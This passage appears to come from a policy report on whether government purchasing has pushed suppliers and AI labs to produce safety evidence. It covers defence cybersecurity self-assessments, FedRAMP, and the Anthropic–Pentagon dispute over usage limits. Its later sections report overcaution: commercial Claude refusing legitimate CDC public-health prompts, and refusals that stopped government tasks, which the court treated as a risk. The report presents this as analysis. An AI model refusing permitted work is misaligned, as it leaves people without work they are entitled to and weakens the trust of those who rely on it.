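Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in several industries for lessons about healthcare. They describe safety cases as an accepted way for a company to show that it manages risk with discipline. But they also report criticism that poor safety cases have contributed to accidents by encouraging a tick-box approach, and cite studies that found too little evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee companies.

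Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of those critics. In a review of her paper, Wilkinson agrees that the evidence is weak but thinks she gives too much space to the Nimrod and too little to writers who have found benefits. He points out that major accidents are rare, and that the effect of a safety case is difficult to separate from everything else that affects safety.

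A safety case that halved the danger of fatal accidents would be very valuable, but nobody could tell from a single fleet's record whether it had worked. Suppose a type of aircraft would have, on average, two fatal accidents over its working life without a safety case and one with a good safety case. The chance of having no more than one would be 41% without the safety case and 74% with it, so a good record could easily occur either way.

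The published record is also skewed towards failure. After the Nimrod accident killed 14 people, the ministry set up an independent review, which examined the safety case in detail and published its findings. When an engineer writing a safety case notices a badly placed fuel pipe and moves it, there is usually no review and perhaps no public record. The Nimrod accident therefore shows that a required safety case can be worthless, but not how often this happens.

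Design changes would be a better measure than accidents. A researcher could take 50 safety cases, find the hazards developers identified while writing them, and count how many led to a change in the product and how many led only to a warning in the manual. Defence contractors should already have most of the records, since Defence Standard 00-056 requires them to log hazards and document how they reduce them. Researchers could use the same count for AI to see whether writing a safety case had changed a model or only described it.

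The Nimrod inquiry offers some support for safety cases. Haddon-Cave harshly criticised the aircraft's safety case, but he concluded that a good one would have saved the aircraft, and he wanted to reform the method rather than abolish it. The paperwork also let him see where the work had stopped, because H73 was on the list. With only a signed statement that the aircraft was safe, he would have found it much harder to establish what the three organisations had known and who had failed to act on it.

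Whether anyone gets that benefit before an accident depends heavily on the buyer. The Military Aviation Authority now has a manual on safety cases, with a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. The ministry also has an unusually strong reason to read the safety cases it receives, because it has a legal duty of care to its personnel and the public, and a named official remains accountable for the risk to life from each system under the standard. An agency that buys a chatbot for drafting emails rarely has as much at stake, and if the chatbot helps a stranger do something terrible, the victims may have no connection with the agency.

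## What earlier purchasing rules changed: cybersecurity, software and green buildings

Governments demanded proof from their suppliers long before they bought chatbots, and there are records of what followed some of those demands. The Pentagon told contractors to score their own cybersecurity. The White House told agencies to collect signed statements from software companies about how they write code. Cities in California required their own new buildings to meet a private environmental standard. There is good evidence that a government's demand changed what other customers bought, but only for the building rules.

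### Defence contractors that graded themselves

Since 2017, companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements. At first they only had to declare that they complied. Schoemaker describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors that found many required controls missing, including some of the most basic.

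The Pentagon responded by sorting its evidence into three levels of confidence. Confidence is low if a supplier has assessed itself, medium if officials have reviewed its security plan and interviewed the supplier, and high if they have inspected the site. Companies also report a score, starting at 110 and deducting one to five points for each unmet requirement, so the lowest possible score is −203.

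Many suppliers still fell short. A 2022 Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers identified hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers the same year, 70% claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum.

These figures are less precise than they look. If the 117 suppliers had 600 unmet requirements, each missed an average of about five out of 110, which isn't terrible. The survey suggests a much wider gap, but a survey doesn't involve inspecting networks, so the 13% presumably rests on suppliers' answers to more detailed questions. Nobody measured what suppliers did before the standard applied. A company that meets 80 requirements today might have met only 40 without the rule. The audits show that self-assessment didn't produce full compliance, but the rule may still have had an effect.

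The Pentagon also handled its own side of the rules poorly. Its inspector general found in 2019 that officials hadn't verified the security of contractors' networks and had failed to mark documents properly, so contractors couldn't always tell what they had to protect. The department didn't set training requirements for its own staff until 2020, three years after the standard became mandatory for suppliers.

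### How MORSECORP's score fell by 246 points

The MORSECORP case shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. The company, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force under contracts that required all 110 controls. The dates come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
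| July 2022 | An outside consultant tells the company that its score is −142 |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about its security practices |
| June 2023 | The company corrects its score |
| March 2025 | The Justice Department announces a $4.6 million settlement |

A score of 104 implies that a company has missed at most about six requirements, since each missed requirement lowers the score by at least a point. The consultant found that MORSECORP hadn't implemented 78% of the requirements, or about 86. Until January 2021, the company also lacked a full written security plan for each of its systems, although its contracts required one.

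MORSECORP had hired the consultant itself, according to The Record. After learning its real score from this outside assessment, the company left the old score in the Pentagon's database for 11 months. A third-party assessment does little to help a buyer who never sees the result. The same problem could easily arise with a frontier lab that pays outside experts to test a model and decides for itself which results to share.

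#### Why a false score can be expensive

The government pursued MORSECORP under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The false claim is usually an invoice. If a contract requires certain security controls and the company knows it doesn't have them, a bill for work under that contract can be false even if the work was excellent. The government doesn't have to prove that a breach occurred. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* (2025) notes that the settlement doesn't mention one.

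The law also lets a private person who knows about a false claim sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. The complaint stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates, which took more than two years in this case. The whistleblower received $851,000, or about 18% of the settlement. These rewards help the government learn about false claims without relying on its own inspectors, who are few and may not know where to look.

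However, the penalty is rare. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the MORSECORP case as the ninth settlement under a cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021. Over 80,000 companies handle the kind of information that the standard protects. Even if all nine settlements had involved such companies, the average company's chance of facing one in those years would have been about 1 in 9,000. At $4.6 million per settlement, its expected loss would have been roughly $500. Meeting the standard costs far more. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports a Small Business Administration estimate of about $388,600 for a small company allowed to assess itself.

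The average is misleading for a company whose staff know its score is false, because any of them could become the whistleblower. The law probably deters deliberate lies much better than it deters optimistic scoring. It could also discourage companies from hiring an outside assessor. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) says this was the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. A company that never orders an assessment has no lower score to ignore, although the law also covers deliberate ignorance.

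The cases continued in November 2026, when the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, over claims for payment going back to 2018. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says the allegations included inaccurate self-assessments and missing security plans, but again no specific breach.

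### The outside check that the Pentagon suspended

In 2020, the Pentagon introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to address unreliable self-assessments. To win certain contracts, a supplier would have to pass an assessment by an accredited outside company. Suppliers objected to the burden, and Schoemaker reports that the Pentagon cut the number of vendors that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. The Pentagon then spent years redesigning the program and writing its rules.

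The CMMC programme finally entered contracts on November 10, 2025, but the first year relied mainly on self-assessments, as Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains. Third-party assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later, but the Pentagon suspended that requirement on July 13, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). In September, it told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations.

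The main reason was cost. The Small Business Administration estimated the cost at $593,800 for a small company that needed an outside assessment, about $205,000 more than for one that assessed itself. The comparison is rough because the two groups probably hold different kinds of information, but it suggests that most of the expense comes from security work and paperwork that a company would have to do anyway. At a congressional hearing in November 2026, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessor and any fixes.

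Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also questioned what certification proves. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment only shows where a company stands on one day. She said the programme also failed to address how to protect a production line. A certified company can indeed let its defences slip a month later, but self-assessment, which the Pentagon kept, has the same weaknesses and is easier to get wrong. The department promised some government-led assessments during the suspension as a partial substitute.

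#### What companies did anyway

Some defense suppliers paid for outside cybersecurity audits months before most contracts would have required them, very likely because they expected the requirement to arrive. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Defense Companies Accelerate CMMC Level 2 Certifications as DoW Continues Three-Year Rollout* describes a surge in certifications after the final rule appeared in September 2025, and names Palantir among the companies that announced one. PreVeil (2026), which sells compliance products, counts about 1,600 certifications at the main level by June 2026, equal to only about 2% of the 78,085 vendors that were supposed to need an audit.

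The suspension didn't stop all of this work. Redspin, a company that carries out the assessments, surveyed contractors in summer 2026 and found that 78.2% already had certification or were still working toward it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Only 23.3% of the prime contractors, which hold the main contracts, said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors.

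Redspin is an assessor with an interest in these results, and companies that answer its survey probably care more than most about certification. Some of the persistence may also be inertia, since 76.6% of subcontractors said they had heard nothing from their prime contractor about the suspension. Still, a requirement that large contractors write into their own agreements can stay in force for a while after the government drops it. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) warns prime contractors to check for subcontract terms that now go further than the Pentagon's.

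The suspension was still in force in mid-November 2026. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. A witness at the November hearing said the task force had concluded that marking sensitive information more clearly offered the best chance of reducing the number of companies facing these costs. The inspector general had complained about the same marking problem seven years earlier.

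### A signature from software companies

In 2020, hackers got into federal agencies through a tampered update to network software made by SolarWinds. President Biden issued Executive Order 14028, on cybersecurity, in 2021. In memorandum M-22-18, OMB then told agencies to get a signed statement from the producers of certain software before using it. Producers had to attest that they followed secure development practices, such as those in a NIST framework. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that the government's cybersecurity agency wrote a common form for these statements.

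A common form saves a company from answering each agency separately, and lets an agency with no security experts ask for the same information as one with many. But this form was still an attestation, and an agency couldn't check it without asking for more information.

OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also said it had distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the dangers of insecure hardware.

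Vought's complaint that the process was unproven is fair, but his memorandum cites no evidence that it failed. Published evidence that the form changed how companies write software is also hard to find. In defence, auditors could compare a company's reported score with what they found on its network. Software companies mostly just declared that they followed the practices, so there was no score to check and no record of what they had done before.

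Some companies probably did change something, because an executive who has to sign such a statement has good reason to ask the engineers whether it is true. A false one could have led to a case under the False Claims Act. A researcher could test this by comparing how quickly federal software suppliers and similar companies that don't sell to the government fixed known flaws before and after 2022. If both groups improved at the same rate, that would suggest the form had little effect.

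Each agency now decides whether to use the old form and whether to write contracts that require a list of a product's software components on request. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes this as a shift from uniform requirements to a decentralized approach. An agency with good security staff may well ask better questions than those on the form, but agencies lose the bargaining power they had when they all made the same demand.

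Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* accepts part of the criticism but warns that the withdrawal could undo the little consistency that had begun to develop in the federal market. Sonatype sells software security tools, so it benefits when customers want such evidence. But its point about consistency is sound, because suppliers are unlikely to invest in a common way of providing evidence if the demand for it lasts only a few years.

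### How green city halls changed private building

In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) ran the most careful test of whether a government's purchasing rule affects private buyers. They studied California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard and asked whether private developers there then built to the same standard without being required to.

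The standard was usually LEED, which the non-profit US Green Building Council runs. A building earns points for features such as water and energy efficiency, and more points bring a higher grade. Developers register a project early to declare that they intend to certify it, and typically receive the certificate two or three years later. Architects, engineers and contractors can pass an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals.

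#### The comparison

The study covers 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green building policies tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded than others, so private developers there might have built greener anyway. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel grouped cities by population and by the Toyota Prius's share of registered cars, a rough sign of how much residents cared about the environment. They kept only the groups that contained both adopters and non-adopters, then weighted the non-adopters to match the adopters.

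The matched sample had 26 cities with a policy and 180 without one. The two groups were also similar in income, education and number of solar installations, which the researchers hadn't used to match them. The researchers left out California's four largest cities, because no comparable cities lacked a policy, and cities that also imposed green rules on private builders.

They then did the same for 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one, matching them with 291 others. The table shows the extra activity for each year that a policy had been in place.

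| Outcome | Cities with a policy | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private LEED registrations | 2.1 a year | 0.15 a year |
| Extra accredited professionals | 9.2 a year | 0.7 a year |

Cities in the first comparison averaged 7.4 private registrations in total over the eight years, so an extra 2.1 for each year of a policy is a large effect. The increase in professionals was about 22% of the average total, though the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

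Private LEED registrations also rose in neighbouring cities, where the officials who adopted the purchasing rule have no say over permits. This helps to rule out the possibility that officials who wanted a green city hall also quietly sped up permits for green private buildings, and that the faster permits caused the rise rather than the purchasing rule.

The results are weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow the same cities over time. Private registrations still grew faster after adoption in cities with a policy than in the matched cities, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The corresponding result for neighbouring cities is statistically significant, but professionals there were already gaining accreditation faster than their counterparts before the policy took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about the coming policy may have encouraged them. Something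 else may also have been driving both.

#### Why private developers followed

Simcoe and Toffel found no sign that the effect was stronger in cities where people already cared more about the environment, as it should have been if green city halls advertised the standard to developers who had never heard of it. They also found no sign that the effect was strongest in small cities with few suppliers, as it should have been if extra demand pushed down the price of green construction.

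They think the policies broke a deadlock. Developers didn't want to plan green buildings until enough local architects and contractors knew how to build them, but those professionals didn't want to spend time and money on accreditation until developers asked for it. A city that committed to building green gave them a customer they could count on, and once accredited, they could work for other customers too.

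This explanation requires accredited professionals and private registrations to each increase the other, and Simcoe and Toffel tested both effects. Policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away were associated with more accredited professionals within 25 miles of a city, and this larger supply led to more private registrations in the city itself. Each private registration, in turn, led to about three more accredited professionals. The first test is valid only if a policy in a distant city affects local developers solely through the supply of professionals, which is plausible but hard to prove. Simcoe and Toffel also cite a similar finding that government purchases of cars that could run on ethanol led local filling stations to supply more of it.

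Simcoe and Toffel call the effect a spillover because private developers changed what they built though they weren't required to. Their study shows that the standard spread, but they didn't measure whether the extra certified buildings helped the environment. LEED rewards design features more than actual energy use, and some points are cheap to earn, such as those for bike racks. Other studies link certification with lower energy use, but the evidence on running costs is mixed.

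### What AI safety evidence has and lacks

Four features help explain why these rules had such different results. The table compares the cases with evidence about the safety of AI models.

| Feature | Defence cybersecurity | Software attestation | Green buildings | AI safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes, with a score | Yes, but no score | Yes, with points and grades | No |
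| Outside checking | Little; the general requirement is suspended | None required | Yes, before certification | Uncommon, and varies widely |
| Penalty for a false or bad answer | Large but rare | Possible in principle | No certificate | Mostly loss of the contract |
| Shared pool of suppliers | Partly | Yes, the same software | Yes, the same architects and builders | Yes for models; few independent testers |

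Three cases can't show which feature matters most, and the studies didn't measure the same thing. The defence audits checked whether suppliers obeyed a rule that applied to them, while the building study looked at private developers, to whom no rule applied. Those developers also had a financial reason to follow the standard, since LEED buildings rent for about 3% to 5% more than others. This may explain more than anything in the table, because a defence supplier gains much less from a security control that its other customers never see.

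AI safety evidence most lacks an agreed standard. When Schoemaker wrote in 2024, NIST's risk management framework for AI was voluntary, and he thought NIST would have to revise it or write a new document before anyone had a standard to assess suppliers against. Newer OMB and GSA rules list documents to request, but they don't set a minimum score for models on tests of dangerous misuse.

The lack of a standard also makes false claims harder to penalize. The Justice Department could show that a score of 104 was wrong because the consultant used the same scale and got −142. Another tester could likewise check a lab's claim that a named version of its model refused 1,960 of 2,000 listed requests, but it would be very hard for anyone to disprove a claim that the lab "tests rigorously for serious misuse". The False Claims Act already applies to AI companies that bill the government, and OMB tells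 agencies to make its neutrality terms material to payment, which should make them easier to enforce under the Act. To have the same power to enforce promises about weapons or cyberattacks, an agency would have to put specific, checkable ones in the contract.

Outsiders already check some AI models, and GSA's clause lets agencies run their own tests. But the defence case suggests that a general requirement for outside assessment would be expensive and vulnerable to political reversal. The Pentagon had a finished standard, accredited assessors and years of evidence that self-assessment was unreliable, yet it suspended the requirement before it took full effect. Checking a handful of frontier models would take far fewer assessors than checking 78,085 companies, which is a strong argument for starting with the models.

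The condition AI meets best is a shared pool of suppliers. The same few labs sell to governments, banks and hospitals, so a change to a main model could reach far more customers than a change in one city's construction industry. In producing evidence, independent testers and red-teamers are the closest match to LEED's architects, and their supply may be limited by the kind of deadlock that Simcoe and Toffel describe. Private buyers rarely ask for an independent report, partly because few firms can write a good one, and few firms train people to write them because buyers rarely ask. A government that reliably paid for such reports could help create the profession, and hospitals and banks could then hire the same people.

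Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where government accounts for a small share of purchases, where buyers gain little directly, or where the standards and technology are already mature. Governments paid for about 26% of maintenance and repair construction in the United States, probably far more than their share of most labs' revenue. AI isn't mature, which makes it more like green building in the early 2000s but also makes it easier to settle on the wrong standard. Simcoe and Toffel note that a sharp pass mark can lead suppliers to aim just above it, including some who would otherwise have done better. If agencies all adopted an easy refusal test in 2027, labs might get very good at passing it, and testers would build their businesses around running it.

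## What government customers have got AI labs to change

Frontier labs have built more secure versions of their products for government customers, and at least one lab has relaxed its limits on what defence customers can do with its models. Government demand very likely caused both changes, but neither produced new evidence about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The biggest confrontation so far between a government buyer and a lab was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about removing limits on how the military could use a model.

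### What a FedRAMP assessment covers

FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorizes cloud services, requires much stronger evidence than a vendor questionnaire. On its older route, assessors test security controls drawn from a NIST catalogue of more than a thousand, following set instructions for each one, according to Schellman, which carries out these assessments. In March 2025, GSA announced a faster route called FedRAMP 20x. Cloud companies on this route have to demonstrate certain security capabilities but can choose how to achieve them, according to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*. To meet the indicator on logging changes to a system, for example, a company could use any logging tool, as long as it can show that the tool works.

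The assessor compares the company's documents with what is happening in its systems, then judges whether that meets the purpose of the indicator. FedRAMP also wants the evidence in a machine-readable form, with automated tests where possible. Afterwards, the company must have an independent assessment every year, report incidents and keep looking for vulnerabilities. This is much closer to audit-ready evidence than a completed AI FactSheet.

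But FedRAMP assesses the service around a model, not the model. Anthropic's *Claude for government*, a page for public-sector customers, describes AI models as "software components, not cloud services" and says their compliance depends on the platform hosting them. An assessor would ask who can read an agency's chat logs, but would have no reason to ask whether the chatbot gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent.

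In August 2025, FedRAMP began moving some AI chatbots to the front of the queue. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions, none of which concerned dangerous misuse. The service needed business features such as single sign-on and role-based access, which limits what each user can see or do. It had to keep customers' data separate and be available through GSA's schedules. At least five large agencies had to want it, unless the government's council of chief information officers recommended it. The company had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

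### Which labs obtained authorization

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to reach FedRAMP's "Low" level by early November 2025. That date slipped, since GSA still expected the first three AI services to reach Low in January 2026 (*AI in Action*, 2025). Perplexity joined the list in November 2025 (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*). On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface that lets other software use its models, had reached the higher "Moderate" level.

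Anthropic has mostly relied on authorizations that other companies hold. The table lists the main ways agencies can get the two labs' models.

| Product | FedRAMP level | Date | Who holds the authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Google Cloud | High | April 2025 | Google |
| Claude in Amazon's government cloud | High | June 2025 | Amazon |
| Claude for Government | High | By April 2026 | Palantir |
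| Government versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | Moderate, through 20x | April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Claude Enterprise | Moderate, through 20x | In process, with no confirmed date | Anthropic, if approved |

The Amazon case shows that a lab may have to do little to gain access to government customers. FedScoop reported that Amazon's authorizations covered Meta's Llama models as well as Claude. Amazon had to prove that its cloud was secure, and both labs gained access as a result.

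### What the labs built, and for whom

OpenAI built a separate government version of its product. A company or agency that already uses ChatGPT Enterprise has to ask about moving to a new workspace, rather than switching on government settings in its current one, and it can transfer conversations but not uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. Software that uses the API has to connect through a separate government address. The government version has extra access restrictions and fewer features, and its web search uses stored pages instead of live ones. But it offers the same flagship models as the commercial API and has the same data retention rules as ChatGPT Enterprise.

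Anthropic's product for civilian agencies, Claude for Government, runs inside a part of Palantir's cloud that already had authorization. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026) describes an environment isolated from commercial customers, with banners that show how sensitive the information on screen is. Administrators get their own portal with an audit log and spending limits. Anthropic says the product currently lacks some of Claude Enterprise's features and has no web or mobile version.

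These changes do reasonably well on the three tests for crediting a buyer. OpenAI reached Moderate eight months after the fast lane opened, and says its engineers had to implement the security indicators, collect evidence and complete several rounds of review. Without government customers, it would have had little reason to build a government address for the API. Building a separate environment is also clearly more than paperwork.

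The case that government customers got labs to add individual features, such as single sign-on and audit logs, is much weaker. Claude Enterprise has both without FedRAMP authorization, and Anthropic offers customers reports and certificates from standard commercial security audits. FedRAMP described the features on its list as "enterprise-grade". It was mostly asking AI companies for things that large businesses already expected.

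Ordinary customers have gained little so far. OpenAI's extra restrictions apply to the government version, and Palantir's secure environment doesn't protect a bank that uses Claude Enterprise. Anthropic's application for Claude Enterprise is the most likely to help ordinary customers. If Anthropic has to tighten security on its main business product to reach Moderate, its commercial customers should benefit too. If the existing product needs few changes, the main result would be more documents.

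FedRAMP is an encouraging precedent for safety evidence. OpenAI prepared one set of security evidence that every agency can reuse, and supporters of government purchasing hope a red-team report would work the same way. A single programme set the standard and arranged for independent checks, so agencies didn't have to negotiate separately. But OpenAI could satisfy FedRAMP without retraining a model or delaying a commercial release, which would have cost much more.

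### Claude Gov and its looser limits

Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes in unusual detail how Claude Gov differs from the commercial version.

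Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, monitors use for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has much lighter monitoring. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block replies, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy for defence users is also looser. By January 2026, it allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only as a contract term. Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing the policy.

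Looser limits can be reasonable. An intelligence analyst has good reason to ask about missile designs, and a vetted analyst on a secure network is less likely to misuse the answer than a member of the public. But someone still has to watch for misuse, and with Claude Gov that is mostly the customer's job.

These differences meet the tests for attributing a change to government demand better than almost anything else a lab has done for a government. Anthropic designed the models for national security customers, kept a stricter policy for everyone else, and changed both its contracts and how it monitors use. However, the changes gave national security customers fewer safeguards, while ordinary customers kept the original ones because Anthropic could make a separate version.

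An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 suggests why buyers may often push in this direction. CDC staff were using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The fix was sensible because a public health agency has to ask about dangerous diseases.

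A refusal annoys users immediately, and they can easily report it. A model that refuses too little causes no trouble in ordinary work, so an agency would have to test for the problem to find it. Unless agencies do this, labs will probably hear many more complaints about strict safeguards than about weak ones.

### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for military staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude.

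Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which extended a demand on one vendor to all of them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for each exception (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be important for national defence. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on grounds of rights. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine them into a detailed picture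 of anyone's life, and Amodei thought the law hadn't caught up with that capability.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a private company shouldn't decide what the military can do. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over his department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the most careful version of this argument. The institute argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. It also argues that officials accountable to the president and the public should make decisions about war.

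This concern is serious because a commander who relies on a system in combat needs to know what it will do, and an unexpected refusal could get people killed. It is also a reason to test the system. The Pentagon could have measured how often the problem arises by giving Claude Gov 2,000 lawful military tasks and counting the refusals.

Anthropic's claim about reliability was testable too. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A buyer that wanted safety evidence could have asked for the results behind that statement. Amodei says the Pentagon also didn't accept Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the models more reliable for autonomous weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence, by comparison, requires the responsible official to know about an existing model's errors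 and weaknesses before a project reuses it.

Tests could have shown whether Claude collects more information about Americans than a user intended, which was one of Anthropic's worries, but they couldn't have settled whether the government should conduct mass surveillance that the law allows.

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security in one threat and its model as essential in the other, and he refused the demand on February 26.

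### What OpenAI agreed to

The Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the designation. Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that even OpenAI later described the announcement as confusing. According to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*, OpenAI "rushed" to make a deal without the constraints Anthropic wanted.

That description may be too simple. The full agreement isn't public, and it could contain limits on surveillance much like Anthropic's, or similar wording with large exceptions. Either way, OpenAI reached terms on surveillance that the Pentagon would accept, something Anthropic had not done.

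The timing fits the idea that the Pentagon's demand shaped OpenAI's terms. But outsiders can't see the contract, so they can't tell how much OpenAI gave up, or whether it would have asked a more patient customer for stricter limits. OpenAI announced amendments within days, after public criticism rather than a new demand from the Pentagon, so it seems to have added whatever protection they contain out of concern for its reputation.

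Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, according to the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two designations and two rulings

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March under two laws, and its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days.

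Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. The district court in California temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, but the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The courts also reached opposite final rulings, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently (*D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, National Law Review).

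| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence purchasing statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether Anthropic's limits fit the law | No, because enforcing contract terms in good faith isn't sabotage | Yes, because training Claude to refuse tasks manipulates how it works |
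| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

#### Judge Lin's reasoning

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government gave its whole rationale in one four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. It first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military installed it, but backed away from this claim in court. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

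Lin thought the Pentagon's behaviour contradicted its claim to fear sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security. The Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with the company immediately after the designation, and the government later discussed sensitive work involving Anthropic's new Mythos model. The military had also given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks, when the usage restrictions were already in place. Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech.

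The judge also made clear that the Pentagon was free to choose a different AI vendor. She objected to the much broader punishment, and struck down Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

#### The appeals court majority

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk. He relied partly on the court's finding that restrictions in Claude had stopped it more than once from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

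Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. He thought the president and the defence secretary were the right people to weigh that risk against other risks.

The evidence for this worry is mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court counted refusals that Anthropic had later resolved. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lin had found that the refusals at the CDC involved commercial Claude, not the version Anthropic made for national security users.

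#### The dissent and what followed

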